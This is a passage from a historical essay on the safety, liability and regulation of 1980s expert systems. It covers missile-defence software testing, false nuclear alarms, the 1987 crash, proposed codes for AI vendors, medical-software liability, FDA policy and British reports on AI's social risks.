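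Another defence, about testing, arose over the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", President Reagan's separate plan for a shield against missiles. David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from an official panel on its computing, told a newspaper that a realistic test would require "a practice nuclear war". Martin Moore, who had written most of the central software for destroying stray rockets at Cape Canaveral, replied in Neumann (1985), in the online digest *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*. Nobody could fully test Moore's system either, since that would mean blowing up a rocket on purpose. If the system failed to fire, thousands of people might die, and if it fired by mistake, it might destroy a space shuttle. He still judged the risk acceptably low.

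Moore showed that people already trusted some systems without a complete test. But a stray rocket obeys the laws of physics and does not try to deceive the software, whereas the enemy in DARPA's own radar story had invented a tactic to do so. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day in August 1985 with the panel that Parnas had left, reported that its members accepted his view that AI, automatic programming and program verification together would not produce the software. They hoped to redesign the defence so that the software would be easier to write.

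Gizmodo later recounted that some academics who opposed Strategic Computing doubted the systems would ever work, while others feared armies of autonomous robots. In practice the programme produced demonstrations. *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes the land vehicle's first, in May 1985, when it had to follow a road, a simpler task than crossing a battlefield. The missile shield was never built, according to Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a collection of his articles from the time.

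### Nuclear launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Supporters wanted the option because an attack might otherwise destroy the missiles on the ground. Opponents feared that the sensors would give a false alarm and that computers would leave people too little time to discover it.

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman explained that the American missile warning system erred on the side of sensitivity and regularly gave false alarms. A moonrise had caused one and a flock of geese another. A failing chip had put random numbers into messages about how many missiles were coming. An operator had also loaded a training tape onto the wrong drive, and the system had treated the exercise as real. Several of these alarms set off the early stages of a full alert. Each time, people had time to recognise the mistake.

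None of this equipment was an expert system, but the problem would not have gone away if it had been. Suppose that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a serious false alarm on one day in 1,000. Suppose also that a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. (All these numbers are invented.) The chance that a given alarm is real is

0.99 × 0.00001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.01

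About 99 in 100 serious alarms would be false because attacks are so rare, even though the system almost never misses one. A cleverer program that reads the same sensors would do little to change this, because it would have no new information to work with.

Officers with a few minutes to spare can check a warning of attack against other evidence, such as readings from a different radar station or whether anyone has a reason to attack that morning. An automatic launch would remove this step, which had caught every previous mistake. Requiring a person to approve the launch would cause the same problem, to a lesser degree, if that person had time only to agree.

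A defensive laser that fires at nothing does less harm than a missile that lands on a city, but senators worried that activating the defences by mistake might provoke the Soviet Union into a real attack. Peace Magazine's *Star Wars* argued that each side already planned to use its nuclear weapons first, and that very fast automated defences would make this more dangerous.

John Darrah was chief scientist of the Air Force Space Command, which ran the missile warning system. He told Marsh's newsletter that the command would be "very cautious" about using AI for this work. Staff recognised an attack mainly from patterns in the data, and he thought the human brain was still best at recognising them. The critics and the people in charge of the equipment disagreed less on this point than the public argument suggested.

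### Computer trading and the crash of 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6 per cent, its largest one-day fall. Many people blamed computers, because large investors used "program trading", in which a computer helps send orders for a whole list of shares at once.

One strategy that attracted particular blame was portfolio insurance. Investors who used it sold as prices fell, so that their losses would not pass a chosen limit. A simple version follows a single formula:

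amount in shares = 5 × (value of the fund − lowest acceptable value)

A fund worth $100 million that must not fall below $90 million puts five times the $10 million difference, or $50 million, into shares and keeps the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10 per cent, the fund is worth $95 million and the formula allows only five times $5 million, or $25 million, in shares. The fund still holds $45 million in shares, so it has to sell $20 million. One fund can do this without much effect on the market. If many large funds do it on the same morning, their sales push prices down further and they all have to sell again.

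This was not an expert system, because its formula came from financial theory rather than interviews with traders, and it had no knowledge base or chain of reasoning. Expert systems in finance were mostly used for other tasks, such as assessing credit or, in Kingston's example, looking for dealers who might be breaking the law. The crash is therefore not evidence that rules taken from specialists produced bad advice.

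The stock market crash of October 1987 is relevant to what can happen when nobody exercises judgement over a program's output. Staff often placed the sell orders themselves, but a person who always follows the program's formula adds only a delay. The danger also came from many firms using similar rules at once, which testing one firm's program would not have revealed. An expert system used by many firms could have had the same effect. Computers cannot be the whole explanation for the crash, though, because markets in countries with little program trading also fell steeply that month.

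### The accident record

Moore wrote in a digest that Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, had started so that readers could share cases of harm involving computers. Its issue of 28 August 1985 includes an accident that resembles the failures people expected from expert systems. A leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant injured 135 people that month. A computer program there could not yet recognise the leaking chemical, aldicarb oxime. The operator misread the program's results as a sign of methyl isocyanate, the gas that had killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, the year before. It then took 20 minutes to notify the county's emergency services.

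Neumann did not call the program an expert system, and nothing in his summary shows that it used rules from specialists. He wrote that the leak "resulted from" the chemical's omission from the program, but that omission explains a confused response better than it explains why the gas escaped. The case still illustrates brittleness well, since the program produced results for a chemical it did not cover.

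The other incidents in that issue had more ordinary causes. A severed cable repeatedly interrupted the radar data at an air traffic control centre in Illinois, and several aircraft came too close to each other. Three lobstermen died in a storm that forecasters missed after a weather buoy had gone unrepaired for months. Expert systems came up only in a reader's question about who would be to blame if a diagnostic program misled a doctor.

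A single issue of a digest that depended on newspapers and volunteers is too limited to serve as a survey of accidents, and even a thorough search might miss relevant cases. When a program only advises, the person who follows the advice makes the last visible mistake, so an investigator may record an operator's error without asking what was on the screen. Hospitals and companies had little reason to publish near misses, and military users often could not. Reports also tended to mention a "computer" or "program" without explaining how it worked.

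A lack of confirmed cases of harm would not prove that expert systems were safe, because the record is incomplete. Many of the most hazardous systems never left the laboratory, so they could not hurt anyone. For those in use, calculating an accident rate requires counting consultations as well as injuries. Digital could compare XCON's problem reports with its orders, but a factory running a system of a few hundred rules on a personal computer may not have known how often its technicians took the advice.

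## Professional standards, legal liability and regulation

Companies that sold expert systems had reason to worry about bad ones even if nobody got hurt, because a few public failures could put customers off all the others. Marsh quoted an official of Advanced Decision Systems, the firm behind the radar analyst's assistant, who said that half of the new AI companies were "no good" and that their only connection to the field was "their ability to spell AI". He expected them to damage everyone else's funding. He was talking about his competitors, but people with less commercial interest had the same worry.

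### The fear of an "AI winter"

In 1984 a panel at the national AI conference in Austin, Texas, discussed whether the field was heading for a crash. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale University chaired the panel, which also included John McDermott, who built R1. Drew McDermott described a worst case in which, within five years, the Strategic Computing programme collapsed, Japan gave up on its fifth generation project, every new company failed and researchers renamed their projects to hide the connection with AI. Some people already called this the "AI Winter". He thought the collapse unlikely, but wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

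Roger Schank, also of Yale, feared what big companies would conclude about AI, and cared little what the press or the public believed. Firms such as Schlumberger, Xerox and Texas Instruments had set up AI groups when there were few trained people to hire, and he suspected that many of the staff had learned the subject from a book. He feared that when these groups disappointed their employers, company presidents would complain to the leaders of the Defense Department, and research funding would disappear. Schank also described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park just for expert systems because he thought they could already hold everything a person knew.

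John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would abandon expert systems. People might overestimate what the systems could do, how quickly staff could learn to build them, how many projects would succeed or how reliable a finished system would be. In each case, he expected them to become better informed and continue. Digital's experience with R1 gives his view some support, because the company nearly cancelled the program but kept it.

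Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted many failures and a shake-out among expert-system companies, but enough successes to keep the government interested. The number of tool vendors did shrink in 1987 and 1988. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University wanted researchers to tell users which problems each method could and could not solve. An audience member from a large company said his group was already trying to drop the term "AI" and was replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems".

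Most of the discussion was about money and scientific talent. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science* magazine, said more about harm to the public than any other panellist. He thought that if people expected physicists to care about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, they could reasonably expect AI researchers to care about the effects of their work.

### An association of vendors

In *Raising the Standards of AI Products* (1985), Alan Bundy and Richard Clutterbuck proposed a way for the AI industry to regulate itself. Bundy was an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, and Clutterbuck worked in social sciences at the University of Sussex. They thought AI could survive honest failures, but that "charlatans and incompetents" might make the field look like a confidence trick. They cited machine translation, which had lost most of its American funding in the 1960s after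 its researchers promised too much.

Their commercial argument depended on repeat business. A typical AI product lasted one to five years, but customers stayed in the market several times as long, so a vendor needed a good reputation to sell them successive upgrades. When the market was small, word of mouth was enough to establish that reputation. As it grew, good firms had to advertise like everyone else, and buyers had trouble telling them from bad ones.

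Bundy and Clutterbuck also thought society deserved protection from harmful products. Their extreme example was a company that claimed to have built a reliable system for launching nuclear weapons on warning. They mainly wanted to stop more ordinary exaggerations, such as advertising an expert system shell for far more kinds of problem than it could handle.

They proposed that responsible companies found an international association. A panel would decide which firms could join and would hear complaints against members from customers or anyone else with a legitimate interest, such as an expert who believed a product was dangerous. The complainant would have to make the case, and the panel could hire academics to investigate disputed evidence. It could reprimand a member publicly, order compensation or, as its main sanction, expel the firm. An expelled firm could still trade but no longer advertise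 its membership.

The panel would judge complaints against a code of practice. As far as current knowledge allowed, a vendor had to describe:

1. what the product did, including its scope, limitations and reliability
2. its known bugs
3. the consequences if it failed
4. how much work users had to put in, and what this would cost
5. the skill and knowledge users needed
6. the hardware and software it required
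7. the maintenance it needed and the cost
8. any social, economic or legal implications that the vendor could assess

The vendor of the pump adviser, for instance, would have to tell the factory that the rules covered only water pumps and that a blocked filter made the program infer vibration nobody had felt. It would also have to explain that a wrong diagnosis could leave a failing bearing in service, and that the technician needed to know enough about pumps to notice the mistake.

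Bundy and Clutterbuck kept the code general because they could not define bad practice precisely. Nobody expected a program to diagnose every disease correctly, but one that worked only on slight variations of the sales demonstration was a fraud, and they saw no obvious place to draw the line. A vendor who claimed that a program could "understand" English could always argue about the meaning of the word. They wanted the panel to ask what was reasonable in each case and publish its reasons, so that its decisions would gradually show how a reasonable vendor behaves.

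Existing rules left a gap for such a panel to fill. The British Computer Society and the US-based Association for Computing Machinery had codes of conduct, but these applied to individual members, not companies. British law punished false descriptions and gave buyers remedies for defective goods, but a vendor could mislead customers without breaking it. Technical standards didn't fill the gap either, because few AI products were similar enough for one standard to cover them.

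### Objections and the fate of the proposals

Bundy and Clutterbuck discussed several ways their association could go wrong. One was that a few companies might take it over and exclude their competitors. They thought this unlikely while the market was growing, because each success brought in customers for everyone, and an excluded firm could start a rival association. But they admitted that too many associations would confuse buyers. Rival associations could therefore weaken the signal to buyers that made membership worth having.

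The association might also protect its members from unhappy customers by accepting weak excuses. Bundy and Clutterbuck again relied on competition, expecting customers to lose confidence and a more principled group of vendors to break away. But customers would first have to notice that the panel was too lenient, which would be hard if, as often happened with expert systems, they could not easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

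A vendor that the panel had criticised might sue for libel. The association would need legal advice on its statements, and its members would need to pay for a defence fund. It could eventually ask governments for protection from such suits, and even for the right to license vendors. Bundy and Clutterbuck saw that a licensing monopoly would make it easier to exclude competitors, so they suggested giving rejected firms a right to sue.

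Bundy and Clutterbuck were less worried that the association would wait for complaints instead of testing products in advance, because testing was expensive, experts were scarce, and most customers in 1985 knew enough about AI to investigate a product themselves. Within two years this last assumption looked much weaker, because cheap shells had brought in less expert buyers. Waiting for complaints is also riskier with a medical advice system than with an overpriced shell, since the first complaint might come from an injured patient. Bundy and Clutterbuck did regret that the association could not regulate government bodies such as the armed forces.

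Three years later, in *Professionalism and AI*, Blay Whitby (1988) called on everyone working in AI to take professional standards seriously. He expected pressure from several directions for codes showing that people were working responsibly, and thought such codes would be largely worthless unless people at the "sharp end" of AI wrote them. He appealed to the people who did the work, while Bundy and Clutterbuck wanted to put pressure on the companies that sold their work. The two approaches could have complemented each other, because a knowledge engineer with a professional code might still work for a vendor that ignored it.

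Neither proposal appears to have led to a working scheme. The Council for Science and Society also made recommendations in 1989, but there is no sign of an association that expelled AI vendors or a code that bound knowledge engineers in general. John Fox had written about the safety of medical expert systems in 1990. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Fox and Thomson (2003) still found no generally accepted standards of best practice for developing such programs, and they would probably have mentioned a trade association that enforced any.

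### Who might have to pay for bad advice

Expelling a vendor would do little for someone its program had already injured. That person would have to claim compensation, in court if necessary, and might be able to sue several people.

Suppose a hospital buys a program that recommends antibiotics and doses. A specialist has told the knowledge engineer the usual dose of gentamicin, a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys and can permanently damage hearing if it builds up. The specialist takes it for granted that doctors give less to patients with failing kidneys, and the knowledge engineer writes no rule about it. The vendor tests the program only on patients with healthy kidneys but advertises it for all adults. The hospital puts it on the wards without training anyone. A junior doctor then accepts the recommended dose for a patient whose notes contain a clearly abnormal kidney test,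 and after a week of treatment the patient goes deaf.

| Possible defendant | What the patient could allege | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Left out a condition that every specialist knows | Never saw the patient and did not write the program |
| Knowledge engineer | Did not ask when the dose should change | Recorded what the specialist said |
| Vendor | Advertised the program for patients it had not tested | Sold it as advice for a doctor to check |
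| Hospital | Gave it to junior doctors without training | Bought it from a reputable supplier |
| Doctor | Ignored the kidney test | Followed a system that the hospital had provided |

A court could hold more than one party responsible for harm involving an expert system. *Expert Systems: A Question of Liability?*, an article in *MIS Quarterly*, warned that knowledge engineers, specialists and users could all be liable, and that many of the technology's supporters might be overlooking this. Hyman, Johnston and Spar (1988), in *Knowledge Based and Expert Systems*, wanted developers and purchasers to define their responsibilities. A contract between a vendor and a hospital could settle which of them ultimately paid, but it could not bind a patient who had not signed it.

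To win a negligence case, the patient would generally have to show that a defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the injury. This is easiest to show against the doctor, because doctors clearly owe their patients a duty of care and another doctor can testify that a competent one would have read the kidney test.

A claim against the knowledge engineer was harder to prove, because nobody had agreed what a competent knowledge engineer did. More than half of the systems in the survey by IBM and NASA staff had no documented requirements, so an engineer who had written none could say that this was normal. A code of practice might have helped the patient. Bundy and Clutterbuck suggested that, if their association ever gained legal powers, a court might presume that a vendor who had broken the code was at fault. British courts already presumed that a driver who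 had broken the Highway Code was at fault, unless the driver could show otherwise.

The vendor's best defence was that a doctor stood between the program and the patient. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, a later article on software and the law, explained that a skilled professional who intervenes in this way can break the chain of causation leading back to the manufacturer. Lawyers had developed this idea for products such as prescription drugs, where the manufacturer warns the doctor and the doctor decides whether to prescribe them. The idea fits the gentamicin case less well, because the vendor had not warned anyone that the program did not take the kidneys into account.

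The vendor might also compare the program to a medical textbook, which gives doctors information and leaves the decision to them. *The wizard behind the curtain*, another later article, rejected this comparison because an expert system combines one patient's symptoms and test results into a likely diagnosis, a step that a book leaves to the doctor. It also objected that users generally cannot see how an expert system reaches its decision. This was less true of a program like MYCIN, which could list its rules. The gentamicin rule would be on the list, but the doctor would have to notice that it contained nothing about kidneys.

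### Product or service?

The patient's chances of winning could depend on whether a court treated the program as a product or a service. Someone injured by a defective product could often claim under strict liability, which requires proof that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Someone injured by a service usually had to prove negligence. Under strict liability, the patient in the gentamicin case would not have to show what a careful knowledge engineer would have done, but would still have to persuade the court that omitting kidney function made the program defective.

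Cannataci (1989), in *Law, liability and expert systems*, examined this distinction between products and services and sought a definition of expert systems that lawyers could use. The programs did not fit neatly into either category. A boxed shell sold in a shop looks like a product, while a system that consultants build for one hospital looks more like a service. The advice itself resembles a specialist's, and patients generally have to prove negligence when a specialist gives bad advice. Cannataci considered the liability of sellers, users and contributors under both professional malpractice and product liability, and took into account that some systems were meant for the general public.

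Courts had begun to distinguish printed information that counted as a product from printed information that did not. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. An American appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, because it did not regard the ideas in a book as a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the judges in *Winter* compared a chart to a compass, since pilots use both as tools. They added that software that failed to give the result it was designed for might also count as a product. A court could compare an expert system to either a book or a chart, because it contains an expert's ideas but people use it as a tool.

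Vendors often tried to avoid liability with disclaimers. Fox and Thomson quoted several in which vendors refused all responsibility for a program's accuracy or usefulness. According to the legal opinion they obtained, such disclaimers gave limited protection even if users had to accept them before starting the program. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 already stopped businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

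Some also worried that too many lawsuits would discourage companies from building useful systems. *Liability for medical expert systems*, a companion to Cannataci's article, repeatedly suggested that legislators might restrict such suits for this reason. That would make more systems available, but it would leave patients or their doctors with more of the cost of mistakes.

### The missing court cases

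For a long time lawyers had to argue by analogy because courts had decided so little. In 2003 Fox and Thomson wrote that there was "apparently no case law" in the United States, Europe or elsewhere on who was responsible when a medical decision-support system gave bad advice. They thought a court would almost certainly find that a supplier owed a duty of care to patients and to the professionals who used the system in good faith, and that a company selling a system it had not developed would probably owe one too. This was a prediction based on an informal study with risk managers at Cancer Research UK and on independent legal advice.

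Injuries could be missing from court records, just as they were from accident reports. An injured patient would usually have found it simpler to sue the doctor, and a hospital or vendor could settle a claim before it reached a judge.

A court did decide a similar case in 2018, long after the first generation of expert systems. According to *Machine learning in medicine*, a patient died after her doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs that a decision-support program had recommended but that were medically unsuitable for her. A medical expert said that the doctor, as an intermediary between the program and the patient, should have checked the advice. The court thought the expert knew too little about programming and gave summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial, for both the doctor and the software company.

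An appeal court later overturned that ruling. Such a decision normally lets the claim continue without settling who was at fault, so the case leaves the main question open. But it illustrates a practical difficulty for patients who sue over a program's medical advice. They may need one expert to explain what a good doctor would have done and another to explain what went wrong in the software.

### The FDA and competent human intervention

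Unlike courts, which act after an injury, a regulator can examine a product before anyone uses it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated medical devices under a 1976 law, and a growing number of them contained software. In 1981 the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, wrote to the FDA about this software, warning in *Software Used in Medical Devices Needs Better Controls* that poor controls could compromise patients' safety.

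The FDA published a draft policy on medical software in September 1987. Software that was part of a device, such as a scanner, would continue to follow the rules for that device. For other programs, Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, summarised the draft as follows:

| What the maker had to do | Programs |
|---|---|
| No registration, listing or notice to the FDA before sale | General-purpose programs; programs that licensed practitioners made for their own practice; programs for teaching and non-clinical research; programs that left an opportunity for competent human intervention |
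| Notify the FDA before sale | Programs that excluded competent human intervention; programs substantially equivalent to existing ones |
| Get the FDA's approval before sale | Programs that met none of the other criteria |

The exemption that mattered most to the builders of expert systems covered systems meant to involve "competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs", in the FDA wording quoted in *Genetic database software as medical devices*. The FDA's example was a professional who uses clinical judgement and experience to check and interpret the output. The program that recommended gentamicin would probably have been exempt, because a doctor had to prescribe the drug, but a program that set the rate of a drip by itself would not have been.

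The FDA was still working out what the phrase meant. The Journal of Nuclear Medicine reported in May 1988 that officials were considering an expert system that gave a doctor a list of probable diagnoses, and wondered whether the list contained enough information for the doctor to recognise when the computer was wrong. They had a similar doubt about a computer that lost some detail when it sent X-rays or other images by telephone, since the doctor receiving them could not judge what was missing.

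Harold Schoolman of the National Library of Medicine thought the need for regulation depended on how people used a program's output. If an expert could interpret it intelligently, its validity was a matter for science. If users accepted it "on faith" and a patient's health was at stake, the case for regulation became compelling. The distinction is sensible but hard for a regulator to apply before a product goes on sale, because the same program might go to a specialist with time to spare or to a tired junior doctor. Research also gave little reason to assume that people supervising such programs would catch most mistakes.

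The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose software could deliver a huge overdose when a technician quickly typed an unusual sequence of keys. The journal's report attributed three deaths and three injuries in 1985 and 1986 to this fault. The Therac-25 was not an expert system, but it was clearly the kind of machine that the FDA wanted to regulate, because its program acted on the patient directly.

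In the other incident, a person did catch the mistake. Howard Dworkin, who ran a nuclear medicine department in Michigan, had a new computerised camera that occasionally combined the front view of one patient with the back view of another. He noticed when a patient appeared to have broken ribs from the front but not from the back. If both patients had had healthy ribs, he would not have had this clue. Dworkin pointed out that doctors chose treatments based on these scans.

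Manufacturers worried about delays, costs and the loss of trade secrets. A representative of their trade association thought the draft would change little for imaging equipment, because it gave the FDA "a hunting license, but they already had that". He was more concerned that inspectors had started asking detailed questions about how software worked. Michael Gemignani, a lawyer and computer scientist at the University of Maine, accepted that manufacturers should have to test for the most common problems, but thought nobody could test every condition. Vincent Brannigan, a specialist in medical computer law, doubted that the agency had acknowledged the resources it would need. He also warned that doctors could be liable for harm caused by software malfunctions.

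Under the exemption, a vendor could sell a program without notifying the FDA if a doctor could check its advice, and could later argue in court that the doctor should have caught any mistake in it. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* described how, decades later in Australia, the clinician's independent judgement similarly helped to shield software developers from regulators.

Watson and colleagues, most of whom worked for a company that sold medical software, reported that the FDA repeated the 1987 draft in another draft in 1989 and used the later one as its working policy for almost 20 years. The agency had still not settled the matter in the mid-1990s. In December 1995 the physician John Sotos asked a mailing list how the FDA should regulate knowledge-based medical systems, if at all. In *FDA & medical software* (1995), Sotos noted that the agency was planning two public meetings as it continued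 to develop a policy. FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1996) announced a workshop on basic matters such as how to define medical software and classify it by risk.

Miller and Gardner, writing for a group of medical and computing organisations, argued that manufacturers, users and patients could not tolerate long delays to important software improvements. They wanted the FDA to exempt most clinical software and concentrate on high-risk programs that left little room for human intervention. Congress included a version of this idea in a 2016 law, which exempts some decision-support software if professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This is stricter than requiring a doctor to be present, because the doctor must be able to see why the program recommended a drug.

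### International safety standards

Engineers in industries such as power and aerospace approached the problem through technical standards. By 2003, according to Fox and Thomson, the software industry was widely adopting IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems that the International Electrotechnical Commission began publishing in 1998. It ranks safety functions from 1 to 4 by how much a plant or vehicle depends on them to reduce risk. Its tables list recommended software techniques for each level.

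These tables listed artificial intelligence under fault correction, meaning the use of AI to work out how a running system should respond to a fault. The standard made no recommendation for or against this at the lowest level and marked it "not recommended" at the other three. Developers could still use the technique at those levels, but they had to justify it to an assessor.

The entry was also not a judgement on expert systems in general. A program that improvises a repair can put a plant into a state that nobody has analysed, whereas ELEKTRA's safety bag could only reject commands. The entry also gave no method for assessing a program that advised a doctor, where the danger might come from a missing medical fact even if the software ran perfectly.

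Fox and Thomson warned that no standard could guarantee the safety of medical software. They adopted the principle that developers should make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means matching the effort to the danger. They proposed a short hazard study at the start of every project, followed by stricter methods for programs that could do more harm. A program that might recommend an unsuitable drug belonged in their highest risk category.

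For such programs, developers would write a "safety case", a document listing the hazards they had considered and what they had done about each. It could also serve in court as evidence that they had taken their duty of care seriously. Fox and Thomson wanted users to be able to read a summary within the program. The junior doctor prescribing gentamicin could then have checked whether the developers had considered patients with failing kidneys.

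## How commentators described the risks at the end of the decade

Between 1988 and 1990 the argument about expert systems spread from engineering conferences to paperbacks, magazines and television. In Britain much of it concerned a 76-page book, the Council for Science and Society's *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-based Systems* (1989). The Council was a charity that studied the social effects of science and technology and tried to start discussion of a subject before serious public debate had begun. Companies, the armed forces, and welfare, educational and legal services were already using programs that gave advice, and the Council wanted to alert the public to the possible benefits and dangers.

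### The Council's report

Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex, who had been writing about the social effects of AI for several years, chaired the working party. Its report, by Sherman, Sieghart and colleagues (1989), had nine authors, including lay people as well as AI researchers. One of the researchers, Alan Bundy, had proposed an association to discipline AI vendors. Richard Thomas, Jim Hawkins and John Nicholls each reviewed the report for the *Knowledge Engineering Review*. The computer journalist David Tebbutt described it in two magazine columns, *Will we let expert systems into our lives?* (about 1988) and *Expert systems present a moral maze* (1989).

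Thomas, of the University of Leeds, recounted in *Book reviews* that the working party thought these programs were most effective as knowledgeable assistants to a human expert, and liked the Japanese phrase "Job Assistant System". Tebbutt passed on two examples from public services. A social security employee could use a program to work through the complicated benefit rules, and an adviser at a Citizens Advice Bureau could use one as a reminder to ask the right questions.

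The working party surveyed finance, law, education, health and the military. In finance, they imagined computers that traded automatically with one another. If all of them were selling and none were buying, the market would "sink like a rock". Even on an ordinary day, the programs might follow price movements caused only by other programs' trading. Thomas suspected that the working party had written this part before the crash of October 1987, since it already seemed dated. If so, they had anticipated the mechanism fairly well, although the selling formulas of 1987 did not come from expert systems.

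The working party argued that battle management systems were too complex to test in a realistic setting, so nobody would know whether they worked until it was too late. Parnas had made the same case against the missile shield. Thomas found the military section "slightly emotionally charged" and wanted a stronger technical basis for it. He thought the discussion of law was the most authoritative.

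The working party described attitudes to the technology with three labels, which Tebbutt traced to the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress. "Believers" expected intelligent programs to improve justice, education and work, and to give individuals more power. "Social critics" thought the programs might well succeed technically but would strengthen those who already had power. They also worried that users would accept advice uncritically, that governments would use the programs against civil liberties, and that armies would let the programs make decisions. "Disbelievers" doubted that anyone could write down enough human knowledge for the programs to do what their builders hoped.

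The working party gave little space in its report to people who did not believe in expert systems. Hawkins, who worked at an industrial technology centre, put this down to its evident belief in the technology. Thomas would have liked a fuller account of the disbelievers' case because it could have helped show where people should not use expert systems. This was a real omission in a report about risk. A social critic may object just as strongly to a program that works perfectly, but someone who thinks, like the Dreyfuses, that rules cannot capture an expert's judgement has a reason to keep a program out of particular jobs.

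According to Tebbutt, the report listed five ways in which a system could go wrong:

1. The information in it is wrong.
2. The rules that process the information are unreliable.
3. The system and the user mean different things by the same term.
4. The program goes astray when it receives an unexpected input.
5. The people affected by its conclusions do not share the values behind them.

Engineers already knew the first four risks well. Digital's staff had found wrong component descriptions and wrong rules in XCON, MYCIN's users could misunderstand the word "adequate", and expert systems were brittle largely because they handled unexpected inputs badly.

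Unlike the others, the fifth risk can occur even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a town ranks housing applicants with a program that gives ten points for each year on the waiting list and five for each child. The records are correct, the clerk understands the questions and the housing officers agree with every ranking. A family with three children in a damp flat, who applied last year, may still object that waiting time counts for too much. Testing the program against the housing officers' decisions would not reveal this problem, because the family disagrees with the officers too.

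Hawkins counted thirteen recommendations, which ranged from education and the promotion of socially desirable applications to industry standards and codes of practice. The working party wanted primary schools to teach the subject, and proposed legislation to prevent anyone from being misled about the nature of publicly available expert systems. It also discussed Blay Whitby's code of conduct for people who work in AI. Thomas called the recommendations sensible but often rather short-term. Nicholls, a computer scientist at Oxford, found some of them too vague or impractical to adopt.

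The working party also reported being "pleasantly surprised" to find "few dangerous or undesirable applications". Thomas thought this was justified by what people knew in 1989, but added that any dangers might become clear only with time, as those of asbestos and high-rise flats had. The finding fits the other evidence from the period, since most of the hazardous systems were still prototypes. But it covers only what a small group in Britain could find out, and Hawkins pointed out that military secrecy hid the systems that worried them most.

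Tebbutt objected instead to judging the danger by counting applications. He wrote that there might be hundreds of good uses, but a single harmful one could destroy the planet. His example was extreme, but the reasoning also applies on a smaller scale. The same reasoning led Rushby to ask how badly a system could fail instead of how well it usually worked.

### Official knowledge, jobs and privacy

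Many of the social critics' fears did not involve accidents. Richard Rosenberg, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, set out the case most fully in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1988). He began with what builders saw as the main benefit of expert systems, that they capture and spread expertise. Once an organisation has written down one version of a subject and put it on every desk, he argued, people may take that version for the whole subject. He compared this to a legal code, in which crime is whatever the statutes say it is.

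Consistency was a benefit in ExperTax's tax advice, but Rosenberg was concerned about subjects such as education and the assessment of employees, where people have never agreed and there may be no single right answer. A program that spread one school of thought in these subjects could crowd out the others, and he compared the result to a state religion. Officials already defended decisions by claiming that the computer was infallible, and he expected more powerful programs to make this easier.

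To show how far the programs had spread, he listed 20 papers from a 1988 conference in Avignon. Their subjects included an adviser for anaesthetists, a planner for nuclear plant maintenance and a program for evaluating personnel. Conference titles are good evidence of what people were trying to build, but not of what was in use.

Rosenberg worried least about some of the uses of expert systems that alarmed safety engineers. He thought quick access to specialist knowledge could save a life in a poisoning case or a remote clinic. His concern began with their use in more mundane work. Sally Johnson at NASA, by contrast, had warned about relying on their advice in emergencies. Both arguments can be right, because an expert system may be better than having no specialist and still make a fatal mistake that a specialist would have caught.

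AI researchers themselves wrote an earlier volume, *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl, 1986). Robert Trappl of the University of Vienna had become uneasy about the effects of his field and persuaded the Austrian government to pay for a study. Researchers from several countries wrote position papers and met for three days at an institute near Vienna. Trappl admitted that inviting only AI researchers risked omissions, and he planned to include sociologists, political scientists and decision-makers in a second stage.

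The contributors disagreed most about jobs. Makoto Nagao expected intelligent systems to create many more jobs than they destroyed. Boden, who went on to chair the Council's working party, expected traditional factory and clerical jobs to be decimated and was unsure whether enough new ones would follow. Nils Nilsson asked what was so bad about unemployment if people could have an income without a job. Trappl quoted a forecast by the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin that rapid technological change could eliminate 20 million American jobs by 2000, or 11 per cent of the total. The forecast covered new technology in general, and Trappl warned that such forecasts involved much guesswork.

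Trappl and Rosenberg both worried about privacy. Cameras with machine vision could follow people through the streets, speech analysis could sort telephone calls, and investigators could match one set of records against another. Little of this required the kind of knowledge base that Kingston or Digital had described. In the literature of the late 1980s, "the risks of AI" often included surveillance and unemployment as well as bad advice, so the strength of public concern is a poorer measure of confidence in expert systems than it seems.

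Boden's own chapter in Trappl's volume dealt more directly with bad advice. She thought that people might become less dependent on doctors, lawyers and teachers, which would have advantages, but that it would be dangerous to replace professional advice with programs that were inadequate or that nobody properly understood. A large system took several person-years to write, and even computer scientists could find it hard to evaluate or change if its original programmers had retired or died. She wanted documentation that made clear what a program actually did, and how.

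### Whether the dangers were new

What Boden described could happen to any large program, and Hawkins noted that the working party had accepted that many of the risks applied to computing in general. He thought this was true even of autonomous military systems. In 1980 Tony Hoare, a leading British computer scientist, had urged American programmers not to use the language Ada where reliability was critical, because he thought it too complex to verify. Trappl had cited the same warning, adding that the back cover of the journal that printed Hoare's lecture advertised "exceptionally fail-safe" military software written in Ada.

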